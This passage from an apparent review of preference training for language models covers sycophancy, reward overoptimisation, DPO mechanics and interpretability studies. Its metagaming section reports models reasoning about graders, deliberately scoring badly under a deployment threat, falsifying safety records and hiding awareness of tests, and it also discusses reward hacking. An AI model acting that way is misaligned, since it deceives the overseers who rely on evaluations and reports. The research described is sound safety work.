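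When the KL penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a comparison of the two kinds of answer by average reward. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, so training can favour the kind with the lower average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If the starting model agrees half the time, the ideal policy agrees 42% of the time with β = 1 but 74% of the time with β = 0.5. A developer who tested a lightly optimised policy would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy, but stronger optimisation on the same reward would increase it.

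The bias in the reward can come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues recount a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Their own paper averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward favours agreement exactly when that average log-odds is positive.

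Counting the raters' choices can give the wrong sign for the average difference in reward. For example, an agreeing answer might win 60% of its comparisons with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% with the tenth, which is excellent. It would then win 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning would be 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the average reward would slightly favour correction.

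The researchers measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then varied the strength of optimisation by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the rewards on answers from a different model, so this tests the prediction on new answers. A policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

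The 30–40% figure comes from questions that all contained a mistake by the user, so it is not a rate for ordinary conversations. The researchers also instructed a model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from what a policy would write without those instructions. The figure implies that mild optimisation should make a model more willing to correct people on most of these prompts. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how many prompts it rises on and how much it changes on each.

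Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this conjecture. Arena collects its votes from the people who wrote the prompts.

They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is β · log(m₁ / m₀) when m₁ exceeds m₀. For the phrase, this formula gives a penalty of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which cancels the bonus. Applying the penalty to sycophancy requires a program that detects agreement during training. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

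### What happens when a policy exploits errors in the score

A reward model also makes mistakes that no rater made, and stronger optimisation is more likely to find them. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured this by replacing the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept improving, but the gold score rose and then fell. OpenAI had seen the same pattern with human raters of summaries.

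For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

R = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.36 when the divergence is about 7. By a divergence of about 55, the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from.

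In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty mainly limited how far the policy moved, and stopping training earlier could have achieved much the same. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from training than smaller ones, but they over-optimised by a similar amount.

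Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a simple selection problem. In this problem, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a starting model writes n answers equally often, a policy that always picks one of them has a KL divergence of log n from that model. On average, the best of n draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n), so a policy with a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K).

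The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest. If p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the policy can at best choose among the compared answers that suit it. Combining the limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

A developer should therefore let the policy's divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Increasing that number from 1,000 to a million nearly doubles the useful divergence, from 7.6 to 14.5, but raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. Under this bound, optimising past that divergence brings no more true reward and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

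Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 prompts from Arena, sampling 600 answers to each. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The curve the rule predicts, the square root of a logarithm, explained 97–99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The rule also held with noisy labels and with two optimisation methods.

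DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have worsened it. Smaller models and those kept closer to the starting model relied more on simple features such as length.

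All three studies use a model's judgement as the ground truth. They measure how far a policy departs from the preferences of a larger reward model or of GPT-4, so any bias in that model becomes part of the target. If the judging model scores confident mistakes as highly as hurried raters do, a policy that makes more of them will appear to be improving.

### Equally accurate reward models can teach differently

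Developers usually choose reward models by how often they rank two answers correctly on a benchmark. Several studies have found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this with reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ between the answers a particular policy is likely to write.

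Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a score of −1, ordinary answers 0.50 and excellent answers 0.52. It correctly ranks any two answers that differ in quality. If a weak policy writes gibberish half the time and otherwise splits its answers evenly between ordinary and excellent, its reward variance is about 0.57, which gives it a strong training signal. A stronger policy that writes only ordinary and excellent answers, in equal numbers, has a reward variance of 0.0001, so it gets almost no signal from the same reward model.

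Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance falls, the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, this minimum time is about 18 times as long for the strong policy, all else being equal. The proof relies on how language models turn their internal numbers into probabilities. When variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat and cannot quickly become steeper.

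They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second model's accuracy can be as low as 2 / n, where n is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers that is 0.2%, the accuracy of a model that correctly ranks one answer above all the others and gets every other comparison wrong. If that answer is very good and the model scores it much higher than the rest, the policy can learn it quickly.

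This theorem is an extreme case. It assumes that the probability of every answer can be adjusted separately, whereas changing one answer's probability in a real network affects many others. The paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general relationship. Sometimes a policy did better when it learned from a proxy with high variance than from the true reward.

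Benchmarks can also mislead because they usually contain answers collected in advance from other models, while during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with almost the same accuracy on pairs like those in their training data can disagree about a trained policy's answers. A more informative test would measure accuracy and variance on pairs from the policy the developer intends to train, and would be repeated as the policy changes.

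### When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

Training with DPO can lower the probability of the answer the rater chose. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's.

For example, a starting model writes each of two answers 10% of the time and something else 80% of the time. After training, it writes the chosen answer 5% of the time and the rejected one 0.1% of the time.

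| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 10% | 5% |
| Rejected | 10% | 0.1% |
| All others | 80% | 94.9% |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The loss has fallen, so the training has succeeded by that measure. The policy is now 50 times as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one. But it writes the chosen answer half as often as before, and almost 15% of its probability has moved to answers that the rater never saw. Those answers might be better than the chosen one or much worse, and this pair contains no information about which.

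DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely because its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. In a separate reward model, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt is harmless. In DPO, the scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so lowering both scores equally leaves the loss unchanged but moves probability to other answers. This displacement happens particularly easily when the two answers share most of their wording, because an adjustment that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the shared words less likely.

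A developer can detect likelihood displacement by tracking the probability of the chosen answers during training, as well as the loss. To find out which answers have gained probability, the developer also has to sample from the policy and read the results.

### Which traits training selects

The formula for sycophancy compares a policy before and after training. A related formula describes the path between them. As β falls and optimisation becomes stronger, the share p of the ideal policy's answers that have some trait changes at the rate

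p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

for each unit increase in 1 / β, with all quantities measured on the policy's current answers. For the phrase with a bonus of 0.3, this rate is 0.003 when the phrase appears in 1% of answers and 0.075 when it appears in half of them. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so a check early in training may miss it.

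Training can also make a trait more common without rewarding it. Suppose "Great question!" earns no bonus, but the starting model uses it in 2% of long answers and never in short ones. Half of the answers are long, and long answers score 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 95%, and the share with the phrase rises from 1% to 1.9%. The phrase becomes more common only because long answers do, so its share can't exceed 2%. Correcting the reward for length would prevent both increases, whereas penalising the phrase would still leave long answers over-rewarded.

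Researchers need to separate such causes to choose a remedy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and Meinke of Apollo Research developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They argue that researchers have relied mainly on qualitative arguments to discuss how traits change, and that measurements would give them a shared way to test those arguments. They report verifying the framework on several training pipelines. Its main intended use is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures directly.

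*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can pass from a judge to a policy through the judge's scores, even when the trait isn't visible in the answers. The policies wrote material such as lists of numbers or syllables, and a rule rejected answers containing the beginning of a hidden animal's name. The signal was small, and optimisation also had side effects. In four of eight runs with one judge, the policy collapsed into listing English number words, and the rule then rejected many of its answers because "eleven" starts with the same two letters as "elephant".

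### Good behaviour that spreads to other tasks

Rewarding a trait in one kind of conversation can change a model's behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether this happens with good behaviour. They wrote realistic scenarios that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. One scenario might test whether a model admits that a scientific conclusion is uncertain when overstating it would be easier. They mixed a small amount of this data into an ordinary reinforcement learning run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training computation.

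The model trained on the scenarios did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. The benchmarks covered deception, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, harmful advice and mental health, among other things, and used tasks and grading methods that were not in the training. The 44 improvements are not independent evidence because the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

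Two further runs tested how far the effect spread. A model trained only on health scenarios improved on tests of deception and general misalignment unrelated to health. A model trained on scenarios from every field except health and science still improved on health tests that doctors had helped to design. The model with the full training was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona, although it responded just as well as the comparison model to prompts asking for helpful health answers.

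Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models on bad medical advice to see whether the good behaviour would last. The behaviour of the model with beneficial-trait training worsened less, especially outside health. This comparison is weaker than the others because the baseline model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an outside replication, had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien had no access to OpenAI's data, so they made their own. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 100 steps of training reproduced the main findings, including the improvement in fields left out of training and the resistance to harmful personas. Two newer open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that the models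 had less room for improvement. Until someone separates these explanations, it is unclear how much of the effect a developer could expect on a different model.

### Learning to think about the grader

Training can also teach a model to think about how its answers are scored. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies this in OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The paper calls it metagaming when a model reasons about rewards, graders or monitoring that the task doesn't mention. In a test where o3 could falsify safety records, its reasoning included "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability".

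One part of o3's training came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. It included no alignment tasks, yet during it the share of answers on alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more. In one test, reasoning about being evaluated increased during training when the model read that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would block it.

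Later safety training did not reliably remove the habit. The table compares the model from late in the ability training with the released version.

| Test | What the model might do wrong | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | Claim to have finished it | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Question answering with a threat to deployment | Deliberately score badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
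| Safety records | Falsify them | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The large improvement on safety records may mean that the model learned to behave honestly, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell these apart. The results on beneficial traits are uncertain to some extent for a similar reason, since a model that has learned what alignment graders reward might also score better on new alignment tests.

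Metagaming is not misbehaviour in itself. In one test, the model reasoned more and more about what earned reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. The researchers also found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious persona, and it rarely succeeded in exploiting flaws in its training tasks. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

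*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why training on abilities would encourage this kind of reasoning. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every task, while a habit that suits one task earns reward only on that task. In the post's mathematical toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is initially, the more variety is needed. If both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. The toy model has not been shown to describe the training of real language models.

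Testing the idea in real models requires a way to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives that produce the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, illustrate the difficulty with an earlier experiment on a game-playing agent. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Their proposed method instils contrasting beliefs in a model about what earns reward. A reward-seeking model's behaviour should follow those beliefs, while the behaviour of a model with some other motive should change less.

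When a model learns to exploit its rewards, the habit may stay fairly narrow. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar settings, but its cheating spread beyond programming only to a limited extent, and tests found almost no other misalignment. The post interprets this as the model having acquired a collection of cheating strategies and a slight tendency to use them, rather than a generally bad character.

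## What preference training changes inside a language model

If two motives would produce the same answers, researchers cannot tell them apart by reading more answers, so they also examine what training changed inside the network. A policy starts as a copy of another model, with the same layers and neurons. Researchers can therefore give both models the same text and see where their activity differs, a method called model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be easier than explaining a whole model, because training after pretraining uses far less computation and probably changes less.

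### Toxic text after DPO

Research on how DPO changes a network builds on a study of one small model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, write less toxic text. They concentrated on the MLPs, the small networks inside each layer. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

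where neuron i always writes in the same direction vᵢ, and the text being processed determines its strength mᵢ. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or about 98,000 neurons in all.

The researchers looked for neurons that promote toxic text by training a simple classifier on GPT-2's final-layer activity for 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The classifier's weights define a direction in that activity which represents toxicity, and the researchers selected the 128 neurons whose directions were closest to it. Several of these neurons make swear words or insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the direction of one of these neurons from the final-layer activity lowered the score to 0.305.

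They then trained the model with DPO on up to 24,576 pairs, without using raters. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia, and the rejected answer was a deliberately toxic one. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons still wrote in almost exactly the same directions as before. They responded less strongly to the same prompts because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to shift the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them.

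DPO had therefore bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making a small edit to the trained model that restored its original level of toxicity. They see this as one reason jailbreaks and further training can undo safety training so easily. They also suspect that DPO's KL penalty favours this kind of bypass, because many slight changes disturb the model's other abilities less than a few large ones.

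### How much the toxic neurons explain

If this account is complete, the drop in the toxic neurons' activity should explain most of the drop in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set each of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to its average activity after DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. The change to the toxic neurons therefore reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, and even less in the other models.

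| Model | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 most toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The last column gives Yang and colleagues' alternative explanation. Some neurons write in directions that point away from toxicity, so strengthening them has the same effect as weakening a toxic neuron. After DPO, 52–58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity, either by writing less towards it or by writing more against it. The rest contributed more. The reduction in toxicity is the net effect of these opposing changes.

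Such small changes can together reduce toxicity more than silencing the toxic neurons. If 100,000 neurons each add or subtract 0.01 along the toxicity direction, shifting every contribution away from toxicity by 1% of its size would lower the total by 10. Silencing 100 strongly toxic neurons that add 0.05 each would lower it by only 5.

The high percentages in the last column are partly a result of how the researchers chose the neurons. They picked neurons that had moved away from toxicity during DPO, so moving them again should reduce toxicity. The figures can exceed 100% because the selection leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selection contains about 239,000 neurons, more than half of those in the MLPs. It reproduces most of the change but is far too large for a person to check as an explanation.

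A further experiment provides better evidence because it uses no information from the trained model. Yang and colleagues took 55% of the neurons in each original model and changed their activity by 1%, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did. It also made the text slightly less accurate, measured by its overlap with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, although DPO may also work in other ways.

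Both studies may make the change look simpler than it would be with ordinary preference data. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic answers by steering GPT-2 with the same classifier that they later used to find toxic neurons, and Yang and colleagues built their pairs the same way. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differed along the direction that the researchers then measured. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, most neurons pushed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

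### Restricting the change to named features

A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons is hard to describe. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by letting training affect the model only through the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They froze the language model and an existing SAE for one of its layers, then trained a small network called an adapter to adjust the SAE's features.

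At each token, the adapter reads the layer's activity and computes a number aᵢ for every feature. Each feature also has a learned threshold τᵢ. If aᵢ is between −τᵢ and τᵢ, the adapter leaves the feature alone. Otherwise, it changes the feature by

vᵢ = sign(aᵢ) · (|aᵢ| − τᵢ).

With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 1.4 strengthens the feature by 0.9, a value of −1.4 weakens it by 0.9, and a value of 0.3 has no effect. The second half of the SAE converts these changes into a correction, which the researchers add to the layer's activity before the model continues. Everything the adapter has learned therefore appears as a list of features to strengthen or weaken, and the list changes with the text.

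Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that does without the starting model. Its loss is

−log σ(β · (average log-probability per token of the chosen answer − the same average for the rejected answer) − γ),

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. They added a penalty on the size of the adjustments so that the adapter would change few features at once. The pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback annotated with ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named objectives. The adapter was therefore learning a reward model's preferences, which may differ from those of raters.

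The researchers compared the adapter with full training, which changes all the model's weights. They trained the smaller model this way themselves, and for the larger one they used a version published by SimPO's developers.

| Model | Training | Preference loss | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None added | 6.99 | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Adapter | 2.58 | 56.1 | 7.1 |
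| Gemma 2 2B | Full | 2.19 | 61.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None added | 6.09 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Adapter | 2.46 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Full | 2.74 | 59.4 | 77.8 |

The adapter achieved 92% of full training's improvement in loss in the smaller model and slightly more than all of it in the larger one, but the resulting models behaved very differently. The larger model kept its mathematical ability after full training but lost it with the adapter. The adapter also made ordinary answers much worse. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

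Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed some features to extreme values. Whatever the cause, the list of features shows how the adapter lowered the preference loss, but not whether full training lowered it in the same way. The difference in mathematics suggests that full training worked differently.

### Style compared with honesty and safety

To summarise what the adapter had learned, the researchers had a language model sort the SAE's features by their written descriptions. Style features concern formatting, lists and punctuation, while alignment features concern subjects such as honesty, ethics and safety. The adapter raised the style features' share of all active features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered the alignment features' share by 44% and 54% respectively.

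A category's share can fall because other features become active, so these figures do not show that the adapter suppressed honesty. A more direct test was to cancel the adapter's changes to one category and measure how much of the improvement in loss disappeared.

| Changes cancelled | Loss, 2B model | Improvement lost, 2B | Loss, 9B model | Improvement lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 0% | 2.46 | 0% |
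| Alignment features | 2.63 | 1% | 2.67 | 6% |
| Style features | 5.12 | 58% | 3.21 | 21% |
| Both | 5.45 | 65% | 4.10 | 45% |

Style features clearly contributed more to the improvement than honesty, ethics and safety features in both models. In the larger one, however, more than half of the improvement remained when the researchers cancelled both categories, so that part came from other features. Cancelling both together also reduced the improvement by far more than the sum of the reductions from cancelling each separately, which suggests that the categories can partly substitute for each other.

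Ferrao and colleagues call the reliance on formatting "style-hacking" and conclude that control over style was necessary to satisfy the preference objective. Another of their experiments contradicts this for the larger model. When they trained new adapters that could not change any style feature, the smaller model still achieved 70% of the original improvement and the larger one 96%. The larger model had used style features when they were available, but it could satisfy the objective almost as well without them.

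The new adapter may also still have controlled style through features that the sorting missed. The language model's categories matched people's only moderately to well, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.76. Some of the descriptions are hard to interpret. The features that the larger model's adapter strengthened most include "French instructions/computer terms" and "Medical/health statistics", which do little to explain why strengthening them would make an answer preferable.

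Style features account for only part of the damage. Blocking them raised the truthfulness score by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one. Answers to everyday requests improved only a little, and the larger model's win rate reached 5.6%, compared with the original 34.7%.

### Features that only look new

The adapter works with features that an SAE found before the training began, so it cannot reveal a concept that the training created. A crosscoder can. It is a variant of the SAE that learns one shared list of features from two models at once. For a base model and a chat model developed from it, the crosscoder rebuilds their activity as

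base activity ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … and chat activity ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + ….

Feature i has the same strength fᵢ in both sums but a separate direction for each model, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model. If chat training created the concept, the base model does not use it, and bᵢ should shrink to zero. Researchers had found many features with a base direction of zero and assumed that chat training had introduced these concepts.

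Minder and colleagues showed that many such features are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. The standard version keeps the number of active features low through a penalty proportional to fᵢ times the combined length of bᵢ and cᵢ. This penalty can erase a direction that the base model really uses. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With fᵢ fixed at 1 and a penalty weight of 1, the crosscoder chooses each length d to minimise

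(true strength − d)² + d.

The best length is 0.5 for the chat model and would be −0.1 for the base model, but a length can't be negative, so the crosscoder sets the base model's to zero. This makes the concept look new, although it was already 40% as strong before training. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

They call the other artefact Latent Decoupling. A crosscoder might represent polite refusals with a chat-only feature, but reconstruct the same activity in the base model from separate features for politeness and refusal. The penalty can be equally low for an arrangement that shows what the models share, so it does not favour that arrangement.

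To detect these errors, the researchers measure how much of the feature's chat direction is present in each model's original activity. They find the multiple of fᵢcᵢ that best fits the base model's activity, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first number by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the example it is 0.4, which is too high for a new concept. The researchers can also use this calculation to find the cause of the error. The cause is Complete Shrinkage if the concept appears in the part of the base activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and Latent Decoupling if it appears in the rebuilt part.

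Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the checks. They fixed this by removing the penalty on length. Their preferred version, BatchTopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of texts. Without the penalty, a concept that is weak in the base model keeps its direction. Limiting the number of active features also makes them less likely to duplicate one another.

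This version labelled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them passed the checks and they were easier to interpret. Some respond to false information or to personal questions put to the model, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. The researchers also confirmed that these features help explain why the chat model's predictions differ from the base model's.

These results cannot show what preference training contributed, because Google trained the chat version both to imitate good answers and to follow preferences. Separating their effects would require a copy of the model saved between the two stages.

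### When a model's stances change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of models throughout both stages, but compared the models' answers, not their internal activity. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from PRISM conversations. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92% agreement.

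Learning to imitate answers changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, moved it 15 points towards supporting immigration and hardly changed its neutrality.

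Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral answers reflect GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides. OpenAI had used preference training on GPT-3.5, so training on its answers may have passed on preferences that GPT-3.5 had learned from raters.

The researchers then trained models on UltraFeedback with three methods. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of supporting, neutral and opposing answers.

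| Topic | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate change | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for some of them, but the 27-point shift on climate change is about 70% as large as the biggest effect they highlight from imitation. With the same dataset, reinforcement learning and SimPO turned neutral answers on climate change into supporting ones, while DPO turned them mostly into opposing ones.

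The researchers attribute the generally weaker effect of preference training to the data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers express almost the same mix of stances, so the labels contain little information about which stance to prefer. When the researchers created pairs whose answers clearly differed in stance, preference training did change the models' stances, though the result again depended on the method. Models in the earlier Community Alignment study likewise learned particular values only from answers that differed in values. Imitation therefore influences a model's stances more than preference training does when developers use common datasets. DPO's large effect on toxicity fits this explanation, because every pair in that experiment paired a toxic answer with an ordinary one.

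### From small open models to current ones

The models in these studies all have public weights and at most 9 billion parameters. Researchers have not shown that preference training changes the largest models in the same way. The methods are also hard to apply at that scale, since a developer needs SAEs or crosscoders for the specific model and reliable descriptions of their features.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed focus partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because Anthropic's recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers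 learn less from reading what a model writes.

Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The tool produces a description instead of an SAE's list of features, so people can read its output directly.

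During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, training rewards the descriptions for helping the copy rebuild the activity, not for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

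If each version of a model has its own pair of trained copies, a difference between two descriptions could come from the copies rather than from preference training. Researchers using the tool to study preference training would need to check that it gives consistent descriptions when the underlying activity has not changed.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could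 compare neurons before and after training without first building a dictionary of features. They would still have to make sense of changes spread over many neurons, such as DPO's effect on toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B, which involved hundreds of thousands of them.

Understanding every changed neuron or feature would not show which preference pairs caused the changes. For example, the adapter's reliance on style could come from a few thousand pairs in which the better-formatted answer won, or from a slight imbalance across the whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues came closer by predicting a policy's changes from its preference data, but did not trace them to individual pairs.

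## Tracing a behaviour back to its cause in training

Developers often notice odd behaviour in a finished model and need to find out which of the many rewards, preference pairs and imitated answers in its training produced it.

### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check cover both words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

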